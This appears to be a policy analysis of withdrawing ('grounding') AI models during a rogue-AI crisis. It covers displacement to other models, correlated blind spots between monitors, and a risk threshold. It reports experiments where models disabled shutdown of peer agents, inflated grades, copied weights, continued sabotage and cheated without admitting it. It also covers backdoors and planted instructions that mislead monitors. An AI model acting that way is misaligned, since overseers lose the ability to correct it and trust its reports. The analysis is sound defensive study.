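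Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other". They don't quite contradict, because a model can be the best available and still lead by very little. But the signatories needed a small lead to argue that the models were safe to release, and a large one to argue that defenders were suffering without them. The larger the lead, the more defenders lost, but the more reason the government had to worry about jailbreaks.

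The size of the lead probably depended on the task. Anthropic's own tests on the Amazon report suggest that the substitutes were nearly as good at reviewing ordinary code. The gap may have been much wider in finding new flaws, since an earlier version of Mythos found many in Firefox that Opus 4.6 had not.

Few defenders could have used Mythos for that search, however, because Anthropic shared it only with members of Project Glasswing, as Korman pointed out. Everyone else had Fable, whose filters were designed to block many requests to find vulnerabilities, including some that were probably defensive. Fable's withdrawal therefore took away a strong programming assistant but not much specialized security help. A month later, Fable was back in service and was one of the models that refused to analyze the attack on Hugging Face.

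Both models were also only three days old when they were withdrawn. Hardly any security team could have rebuilt its procedures around them by then, and most could return to what they had used that Monday. Anthropic wrote that access to its other models would not change, so the Glasswing partners may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview, the previous version. A model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would be much harder to give up.

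None of the reports on the letter names an attack that succeeded or a repair that was delayed because of the withdrawal, but they came out within three days of it, probably too soon to identify one. William Wright, the chief executive of Closed Door Security, who had not signed the letter, predicted "huge logistical problem[s]" for partners in critical industries. In its June 30 post, Anthropic thanked users for bearing with the disruption and mentioned no security incident, though it had good reason to publicize one.

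That is weak evidence that the withdrawal did no harm. If a security team missed a flaw in June because it was using a weaker model, nobody would know until an attacker found it, and perhaps not even then. Organizations rarely publish their near misses. But defenders already had a large backlog of unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so 19 days of slower searching probably did not leave them without flaws to patch.

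In late June the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A defender who wanted something better than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would have found the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic restricted. Plans that rely on switching developers during a grounding should allow for this, since a government alarmed enough to restrict one company's best model may well restrict its rival's.

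### Traffic on OpenRouter

The withdrawal looked like an opportunity for Chinese developers. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic cut off access, and its founder emphasized the model's openness. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that developers and businesses around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute saw the rally in Zhipu's shares as a sign that investors had recognized the opportunity. The rally reflects what investors expected users to do, but it doesn't show whether users switched.

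The best public data on what users did come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from many companies and publishes how many tokens of text each model processes. Chinese models lead American ones there, as they did well before the order. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) described a Chinese lead in March. American models narrowly retook the lead in the week of April 13, according to Coinlive. Chinese models regained it about two weeks later and had held it for six weeks by June 8, as PulseAugur's *Chinese AI Models Lead Global API Calls for Six Weeks* noted four days before the order.

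Chinese models have kept their lead over US models since. Yicai's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported their 20th straight week ahead in September, and Yicai's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported their 30th in November. The table gives weekly volumes in trillions of tokens. The national figures appear to count only the most-used models, which would explain why they add up to less than the total.

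| Week in 2026 | Chinese models | US models | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 13–19 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 20.6 |
| September 7–13 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 |
| November 16–22 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 210 |

The order can't have caused a lead that existed before it. It might still have widened the lead, which could be tested by checking whether the Chinese share grew faster in the second half of June than just before. That test would be difficult because traffic varies so much from week to week. American models' traffic rose by 32% in one week in September and by almost 30% in one week in November, so a change of ordinary size in June could easily be noise. Total traffic on the platform was 47.1 trillion tokens in the week ended June 15, up from 44.6 trillion the week before, according to Hwang. That is modest growth for a platform expanding this quickly, and most of that week came before the order.

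Someone who believes in displacement could point to American companies in particular. On July 7 Quartz (2026) reported that these companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since February 8, peaking at 46%. Two weeks later Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* put the share at about 58%, down from a brief high of 63% in the first week of July.

The two reports probably measure the share differently, since a rise from 46% to 63% within about a week, right after the withdrawal, would be extraordinary. The high also came in the week Fable returned, whereas displaced users should have moved in June. Some may have moved late, after testing the alternatives, but by then they also had GLM-5.2 to try.

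Other figures suggest that most of the shift happened before the order. In early June the investor Tunguz calculated that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, handled 69.1% of the OpenRouter traffic he could classify. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) puts their share at 31% in the first week of December 2025 and 73% in the week of November 9, 2026. If the two calculations are comparable, the share rose by about 38 points in the six months before the order and by about four in the five months after it.

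### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter's figures would probably miss most of the people the withdrawal affected. They exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that organizations run on their own machines. A programmer who lost Fable in Anthropic's own coding tool and went back to Opus 4.8 would not appear in them. The customers who appear have chosen a service built for switching between models, so they are likely to switch more readily than a hospital would.

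Token counts also exaggerate the importance of cheap models. By November, 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from accounts that behaved like AI agents, which send their earlier work back to the model at every step. In October, the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request. About 90% of one popular DeepSeek model's traffic was stored text being reread, at less than a cent per million tokens. Spending by OpenRouter's customers follows the opposite pattern, with nearly three-quarters still going to closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters.

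Spending data from outside the platform show a much smaller change. Ramp, which handles business expenses, tracks what its customers pay for AI. Among those that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. These data also miss businesses that download a model and run it themselves, but they make a mass departure in June look unlikely.

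### Why American companies use Chinese models

Most companies that explain their choice cite price. An OpenRouter analyst quoted by Quartz said that open-source Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said it was switching to save money. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) describes similar experiments at other companies, including the delivery service DoorDash.

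The cheaper models have also become good enough for much of the work. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, used GLM-5.2 for his calendar, documents and email, then moved many daily tasks to another Chinese model, Kimi K3, within days of its release in July. He found it "snappier" than Claude Fable. A speaker in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) compared such models to a Honda, which is enough for people who don't need a luxury car. Fortune adds that companies can adapt open-weight models to their own needs and worry less that a supplier will use their data to train a competing product.

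These reasons all existed before June 12. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, told Yicai that adoption accelerated from May to June. Price and new releases could explain that acceleration at least as well as the order could.

Customers who care most about price have often left the most expensive American models already, so a grounding would affect those who presumably stay for the quality. If they lost one model, many would try another leading American model first and a Chinese one only if that failed. But more companies now have a Chinese model connected and tested alongside an American one, and in an emergency they could move their work to it within minutes. The price trend may therefore make users switch to Chinese models faster in a future grounding, even if the June order caused little switching.

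### Whether the substitutes are riskier

Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards against misuse were stronger than those of any earlier model on the market, and that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested them and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, almost everyone who left Fable moved to a model that would refuse less. This can help honest security teams, as Hugging Face found when GLM-5.2 did work that Claude would not. It would also help criminals, although the models they moved to would be less capable.

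Developers also can no longer monitor users who leave. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable's customers for 30 days so that it can find and stop misuse. When an organization runs a downloaded model on its own machines, nobody outside it has a similar record. In a takeover attempt, investigators would want to know whether the rogue AI was working through customers' accounts, and this would be harder to find out if a grounding had pushed customers to downloaded models.

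A defender most needs to know whether the substitute model will behave properly. Its country of origin is a poor guide, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on American models. Those agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than help an attacker, but a model that fakes its results could report a network as clean to a security team without having checked it.

Government testing has raised a different concern about Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. A rogue AI could plant such instructions in files a defender's model has to read. DeepSeek has replaced that model several times since, so the ratio is a poor guide to its current models. Defenders should still test any substitute for this weakness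 before relying on it.

Many American users use Chinese models through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States, Michigan Public reports. This addresses the worry that a foreign company could read their files and gives American officials a company to contact if the model has to be shut down, but it doesn't fix faults in the model itself.

Some substitutes may be related to the model they replace. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of using covert methods to build it from Anthropic's Fable. American companies have made similar accusations about distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and Beijing calls such accusations groundless. If the accusation against Moonshot is true, a customer who switched from a grounded Claude model to K3 would have moved to a model built partly from Claude. K3 might have the same fault,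 depending on what the fault was, but grounding only the American developer's models would not have covered it.

### How a rogue-AI crisis would differ

Officials issued the June order because they feared that customers would get around Fable's safeguards and misuse it. Nobody suggested that the model itself was disloyal. Officials could therefore restore Mythos 5 to selected organizations after two weeks, because the model was safe enough with trustworthy users. In a takeover attempt, they would doubt the model itself, whoever was using it.

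The order also covered only two versions of one model. Users could easily switch to Opus 4.8, which the same company had made with presumably similar methods. An order covering every model related to a rogue Claude would probably have removed Opus 4.8 too. The mild effects of the June withdrawal are therefore a poor guide to what a broad grounding would do, though they are a fair guide to the effects of removing only a developer's newest model.

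Users might also respond differently after a real attack by an AI. Many people in the industry thought the June order was a mistake, and it came during a long dispute between Anthropic and the administration. A company that sees a shutdown as arbitrary has good reason to find a supplier outside US jurisdiction. After an attack, some companies might instead stop using AI for a while or follow official advice on which models were safe.

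Defenders faced no AI attack in those 19 days, so a team that lost its best model could work more slowly and catch up in July. During a takeover attempt, it might have only hours. The time needed to connect and test another model hardly mattered in June, but in an attack that delay could cause most of the harm from the grounding.

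## Whether models related to the attacker can be trusted to fight it

A model related to the rogue AI could fail the defenders in three ways, and different evidence would reveal each:

- It could work honestly but miss what the attacker does, because both models have the same blind spots. Testers would see it miss the attacker's work more often than equally well-hidden attacks from elsewhere.
- The attacker could manipulate it with misleading inputs that also work on its relatives. Testers would find that an input that misleads one model misleads its relatives more often than it misleads unrelated models.
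- It could recognize the attack and choose to help. Testers would see it report a planted trace when the trace seems to come from a human criminal, but leave out the same trace when it seems to come from a related AI.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Most pairs of detectors are neither fully independent nor identical in what they miss. Suppose each detector misses a share q of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The share that both miss is then

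q² + r·q(1 − q)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the covariance, the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The table shows the results for q = 0.1.

| Correlation r | Attacks both detectors miss | Chance that the second misses an attack the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.40 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.50 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.68 | 7.1% | 71% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

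*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often AI forecasters got the same questions wrong. The correlation averaged 0.68 between separate runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. If detectors behaved like these forecasters, replacing a second copy of a model with a different model would cut the share of cases both detectors miss from 7.1% to 4.6%. That is about two-fifths of the improvement that a fully independent detector would bring.

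Adding models to a group helps less when the models are correlated. At a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that when all the models in a group are equally correlated, the group's error rate can level off above zero no matter how many models it includes.

A weaker model can therefore make a better backup than a stronger one. Suppose the main detector misses 10% of attacks and the backup misses 20%, but the correlation between their misses is only 0.2. Then 4.4% of attacks would get past both, compared with 7.1% for two copies of the main detector.

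These figures are based on the assumption that attacks aren't aimed at the detectors' weaknesses. A rogue AI that knew what the defenders' models tended to overlook could concentrate on that, and both detectors might then miss nearly everything it did. The averages are more accurate for an attacker that doesn't know the defense well.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In a method called N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

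In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and then the researchers ran it on a million more.

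The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed together. Based on the researchers' statistics, independent failures would have caused this only about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities still made the same mistakes. Several had trouble with the same geometry, and some forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

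Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence had failed for this one problem, and they allowed that several versions might still be more reliable than one. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used three programming languages and 23 models from several companies, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different coding agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many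 shared the mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them.

Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed more than 10,000 times. Voting couldn't remove a fault that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. A second opinion from another model therefore protects well against an unusual mistake, but much less well against one that models commonly make.

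A larger test covered twelve models and 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Ghanem (2026) reports in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that voting among five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

### How often language models make the same errors

The most extensive evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the second leaderboard, where questions had more options,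 the figures were 42% and 13%. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the models' errors were correlated on that task too.

The 60% can't be used as r in the formula because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while r measures how often they are wrong together. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two people who were both wrong would probably agree more than 33% of the time too.

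Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the first, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company. Agreement was about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. A grounding order based on who made a model would therefore miss much of the similarity. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

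Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They developed a similarity score that is 0 when two models agree no more often than their accuracy predicts, and 1 when they always agree. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group.

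The researchers also had nine models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across the judges, the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. It fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

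A simpler explanation for this apparent favoritism is that a judge with a false belief will mark the same belief as correct. A related model could approve the attacker's work for the same reason, even without aiming to help the attacker.

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but the pattern has persisted in newer tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. However, answering exam questions is very different from reading security logs.

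On 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one of those 15 models was right. Exam candidates can't use this because they don't know which model to believe, whereas defenders looking for an intruder can investigate anything that any model flags. They would have more false alarms to check, but a single model without the shared blind spot would be enough to alert them.

### Whether another developer's model is independent

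Ghanem argues that a different company name is weak evidence that a model is independent of the attacker, so defenders who switch developers may still be relying on a related model. Companies train on much of the same public text and code, build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks. They also train models on other models' answers, as Moonshot allegedly did with Claude Fable.

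*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models from rival companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors were highly correlated (0.74 to 0.82), and the paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because an event that surprises everyone will make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing in common. Some attacks are also harder to detect than others, so even unrelated detectors will miss some of the same ones.

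Independence is also a property of a pair of models, so the same model may be a good check on one attacker and a poor one on another. Ghanem proposes a ratio for measuring independence in software development, where one model writes code and another checks it for flaws. The ratio is the share of the first model's flaws that the checker misses, divided by the share it misses when the flaws come from an independent source. A ratio of 1 means the two models are independent, and anything higher means they share blind spots.

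Before a crisis, defenders could adapt this test by having one model stage a break-in on a practice network and other models investigate it. They could then compare the results with how well the same models investigate break-ins staged by people. They would need to repeat the tests whenever a developer updated a model. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether models fail together across building, defending and attacking software.

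Ordinary software is more reliably independent. A program that checks code for a known type of memory error isn't trained on the text that language models learn from, so it won't share their blind spots. But ordinary software detects only the types of problem its makers had in mind. A monitoring program won't flag an administrator's login at an unusual time unless someone wrote a rule for that.

People are also fairly independent of models, although they can lose that independence quickly. Someone who reads a model's conclusion first tends to adopt its assumptions, and experts grow less watchful when a system is usually right. Analysts checking an untrusted model should therefore look at some of the evidence before seeing its answer.

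### Inputs that mislead a whole family

The security expert Dan Geer and several co-authors made a similar argument about operating systems in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's software, so the same viruses and worms could infect most of them at once. They wrote that the only solution was to avoid a monoculture, in which nearly everyone uses the same system.

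Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a danger but found the report "strangely unsatisfactory" and noted that it came from an industry group campaigning against Microsoft. People also disagreed about whether software monocultures existed. In that debate, *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) compared them to single-crop farming, which needs ever more energy, fertilizer and other inputs.

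Uniformity also has advantages. When everyone uses the same system, defenders have only one system to understand, and one repair can protect everyone. For example, a developer that fixes a fault in a hosted AI model fixes it for every customer at once.

Microsoft later found a way to add variety without giving up its common system. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that the company decided to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it harder for viruses and worms to attack. Geer, who had lost his job after the 2003 report, felt "total vindication". Varying a language model this way would probably be harder, because its weaknesses come from what it has learned.

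The monoculture argument applies most directly to manipulation. Ghanem cites experiments in which inputs designed to fool one machine-learning system also fooled others, and did so more often when the systems had similar structures. Most of these systems were simpler than today's language models. But a rogue AI would be unusually well placed to mislead related models, because it could predict their responses from its own.

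Related models could also share a hidden weakness if someone tampered with the data they all learned from. Further training may not remove it. Ghanem describes an experiment in which a model that had learned to insert flaws into code in response to a trigger kept doing so after safety training. Defenders therefore can't assume that stricter safeguards added later make a related model safe.

Using an unrelated model would reduce this risk but not remove it. Two unrelated models may run inside the same software and read the same files, so one malicious file can reach both. An unrelated model may also be easier to fool in general, as the US government found with an earlier DeepSeek model. Defenders need to know whether a substitute is related to the attacker and how well it resists manipulation.

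### Whether models protect other models

A model that deliberately helped the attacker would be the most dangerous, because it could choose when to fail. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested something close to this in 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the researchers gave seven leading models routine work at a fictional company, such as grading another AI agent or managing its files. If a model did the work faithfully, the company would shut the other agent down.

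All seven models prevented the other agent's shutdown at significant rates, though nobody had told them to. Some raised the other agent's marks or copied its parameters to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other agent before. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused the task. The researchers don't know why, but possible explanations include role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

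A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, supports the main finding but suggests that the size of the effect is uncertain. It retested five of the models, which again tended to protect other agents, more so when they had worked well together. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because Google had changed the model, in which case the results of a loyalty test can go out of date without anyone noticing.

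The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job. The four models tested this way protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence that AI systems are not especially loyal to each other, though a model that falsifies its reports out of sympathy is still a bad defender.

Neither experiment closely resembles a takeover attempt. The other agents had done poor work, whereas a rogue AI would be attacking hospitals and banks. When the researchers varied how well the two agents had cooperated, the models protected uncooperative agents least. A defender's model would presumably have no friendly history with the attacker, so there is some reason to expect it to protect the attacker less than the highest figures suggest.

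Tests of sabotage are closer to what defenders would worry about. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models play research agents inside AI companies, and in some tests checked whether they would continue sabotage that had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in none.

All four models come from Anthropic, so sharing a developer evidently doesn't give models the same tendencies. If Mythos Preview had gone rogue, a broad grounding order could have removed a model that never continued sabotage in this test. But AISI advises caution, because its tests covered few kinds of misbehavior and models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. A disloyal model that recognized the test would have good reason to behave well during it.

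Some failures that look like disloyalty also have a simpler cause. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge code and other actions. The models were too lenient about what they had just done. In one setting, this leniency made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in its files. The researchers call such failures "collusion-like" because they resemble two AI systems covering for each other, but they don't think these models were scheming.

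The leniency mostly disappeared when a model judged another model's work, or its own work in a new conversation. Telling it who had written the code made little difference. This is fairly reassuring for defenders, who would normally give a model the attacker's logs in a new conversation. It also means that one overly generous report doesn't prove the model has started helping the attacker.

The evidence for disloyalty is weaker than the evidence for shared blind spots, because researchers have checked hundreds of models for the same errors but have tested loyalty in only a few models, in artificial situations. Still, even a low rate of betrayal may be too high if one betrayal could expose a whole network, so defenders have to consider how much harm a model could do as well as how likely it is to betray them.

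### Work that can tolerate an untrusted model

Defenders don't have to trust a model if they can check its work quickly without relying on related models. Checking is easiest when the model produces a definite result, such as a key that decrypts the attacker's traffic. A report that it found nothing is the hardest to check, because people would have to repeat the whole search to be sure.

| Work | How people can check it | Suitable for an untrusted related model? |
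|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling the attacker's traffic | Try the key and see whether the result makes sense | Yes |
| Pointing out suspicious files or machines | Look at the evidence for each one | Yes, as an addition to other searches |
| Finding software flaws | Reproduce each flaw on an isolated computer | Yes, but it may withhold the most important one |
| Writing patches | Test them and have independent reviewers read them | Only when there is time for a careful review |
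| Declaring a machine or network clean | Repeat the search by other means | No |
| Watching for attacks or monitoring other AI systems | Plant test attacks, which show only some omissions | No, unless something independent watches too |
| Isolating machines or using passwords without approval | Review the actions afterward, when the harm may be done | No |

Checking can work well for software flaws, because an engineer who can reproduce a flaw doesn't need to know whether the model that found it is loyal. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, AI systems worked without human help on software in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. Ghanem reports that they found 54 of them and produced acceptable patches for 68% of those. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws.

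Patches are harder to judge because tests can show that a patch stops one attack and doesn't break the program, but may not reveal a weakness that the model added on purpose. A related model could still suggest where the repair should go, and a person or an unrelated model could write the patch.

Asking the model whether it did the work honestly is a poor substitute for checking it. In separate tests, AISI found that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

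Even for actions that people can easily undo, ordinary security software or an unrelated model would be safer than a model related to the attacker. Ghanem suggests letting AI act at machine speed within limits a person sets beforehand, for example by isolating a computer that is sending out stolen data. This works well when the main worry is an honest mistake, but a disloyal model could stay within the same limits and isolate the defenders' own computers at the worst moment. Reversing that an hour later might be too late to help.

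Hugging Face's investigation in July included some work that was easy to check and some that was hard to check. Once the team had the key to the agents' traffic, anyone could see that the key worked. But it was harder to confirm that the list of stolen passwords was complete, so a disloyal model could have left some out for the attacker to use.

Defenders can guard against such omissions by letting an untrusted model add items to the repair list but never remove any. If the model reports that a password was stolen, they replace it. If it says a password is safe, they ignore that claim and replace the password unless they have other reasons to be sure it's safe.

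## Weighing lost defense against the risk of betrayal

A simple formula can combine the probability that related models would betray the defenders with the harm from each possible mistake. It gives a threshold probability of betrayal, above which grounding is the safer choice. Nobody has measured the quantities in the formula, so the values in the examples are illustrative.

### Deriving the threshold

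The formula uses four quantities:

- p is the probability that the related models would help the attacker.
- a is the added chance of catastrophe if they would help the attacker and officials leave them running.
- b is the added chance of catastrophe if they are trustworthy and officials withdraw them, after defenders have switched to the best available substitutes.
- d is the added chance of catastrophe from displacement.

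Leaving the models running adds risk only if they are disloyal, so the expected added risk is p·a. Grounding them costs the defenders honest help only if the models are trustworthy, but it causes displacement either way. Its expected added risk is (1 − p)·b + d. Grounding is therefore better when

p·a > (1 − p)·b + d

which rearranges to

p > (b + d)/(a + b)

Doubling a, b and d together doesn't change the threshold. Officials therefore need to know only how much worse a betrayal would be than losing honest help, not the absolute chance of catastrophe. If displacement would do as much harm as betrayal, the threshold reaches 100% and grounding never makes sense.

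Doctors use the same reasoning when they aren't sure whether a patient has a disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If grounding is the treatment and disloyalty is the disease, B is a − d and H is b + d, which gives the same threshold as above.

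Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula fails if the probability and the outcomes overlap, because it then counts the same harm twice. Officials could make a similar mistake. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the models are disloyal, but half of all disloyal models would fail to do any damage. If the estimate of *a* already allows for those failures, *p* should stay at 30%. Officials who cut it to 15% would count the failures twice and might leave models running that they should ground.

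### Three cases and a reserve

The last two columns of the table show the added risk of catastrophe when the chance of betrayal is 15%.

| Case | a | b | d | Threshold | Risk if left running | Risk if grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 24% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Good substitute | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 10% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Checkable analysis only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 60% | 0.8% | 5.3% |

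In the baseline case, a betrayal is four times as harmful as the loss of honest help, and officials should ground the models if they think betrayal is more than 24% likely. Having a good substitute for the models lowers the threshold to about 10% because defenders lose little by switching. Limiting the models to analysis that people can check raises the threshold to 60% because a disloyal model can do much less damage.

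The 60% figure is probably too high, because it assumes the limits don't make the models less useful. If the limits reduced the value of their help from 0.05 to 0.03, the threshold would be 50%.

Officials can also compare three options: leaving everything running, keeping a restricted reserve for defenders, and grounding everything. Suppose the restrictions cut the harm from betrayal to 0.05 and the value of honest help to 0.03. Ordinary customers lose their models under a reserve too, so displacement still adds 0.01. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best option is to leave everything running if p is below about 18%, keep the reserve if p is between 18% and 38%, and ground everything if p is higher.

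The reserve does well here only because the restrictions work. If a disloyal model could get around most of them, so that a fell only to 0.15, the reserve would not be the best option at any value of p.

### What each view assumes

People who agree on how likely betrayal is can still disagree about grounding. Suppose two officials both put the chance of betrayal at 10%. One thinks the substitutes are poor and sets b at 0.15, which gives a threshold of 46%, so the models should stay on. The other thinks the substitutes are good and that a disloyal model with access to thousands of networks would be disastrous. This official sets a at 0.50 and b at 0.01, which gives a threshold of about 4%, so the models should be off.

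Supporters of a reserve try to change the values instead of choosing between these estimates. Restrictions lower a, and a tested backup lowers b.

Hugging Face's success with an open-weight model suggests that b is small for reading logs, and the June withdrawal suggests that d is small when a developer loses only its newest models. Both could be much larger under an order that covered most leading models. This evidence is about hours of delay and shares of traffic, so somebody would still have to judge how much a lost day adds to the chance of catastrophe.

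Defenders have more control over *a*, because it depends largely on what the models can reach. A security team can list the passwords, machines and networks a model has access to, and revoke some of that access.

The least certain value is p. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why nobody can yet calculate the probability of losing control of an AI: there is no accepted way to break the event into steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of how models tend to behave are still immature. All three also apply to estimates of p.

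Theory doesn't narrow down the risk of betrayal much. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that a misaligned AI that people might shut down would almost always have an incentive to confront them at some point. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that both formal and informal arguments of this kind need substantial further assumptions and evidence. An AI that resists its own shutdown also wouldn't necessarily help another AI.

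Much of the earlier theory addresses a different question from whether people should switch off a machine they depend on. The "off-switch game", which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds on, is about when a machine that is unsure what people want should let them decide.

If officials can say only that p is between 2% and 40%, they can't use the baseline threshold of 24% to decide what to do. They would probably achieve more by restricting the models' access and testing substitutes than by trying to estimate p more precisely.

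The answer also depends on values. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients give the harms of treatment more or less weight than the harms of disease. If officials gave double weight to harm caused by their own order, the baseline threshold would rise from 24% to 40%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes permanent disasters from recoverable ones. If betrayal were more likely to cause a permanent disaster and officials doubled its weight for that reason, the threshold would fall to 13%.

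### Suspending a vaccine during a pandemic

In March 2021 several European governments suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare blood clots. Like officials considering a grounding, they had to decide whether to withdraw a defense during an emergency, before they knew how dangerous the defense was.

Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*, reject what they call "simple precaution", which puts avoiding harm from the vaccine ahead of any benefit from using it. Applying simple precaution to the grounding formula would set b and d to zero. The threshold would then also be zero, so any suspicion would justify grounding.

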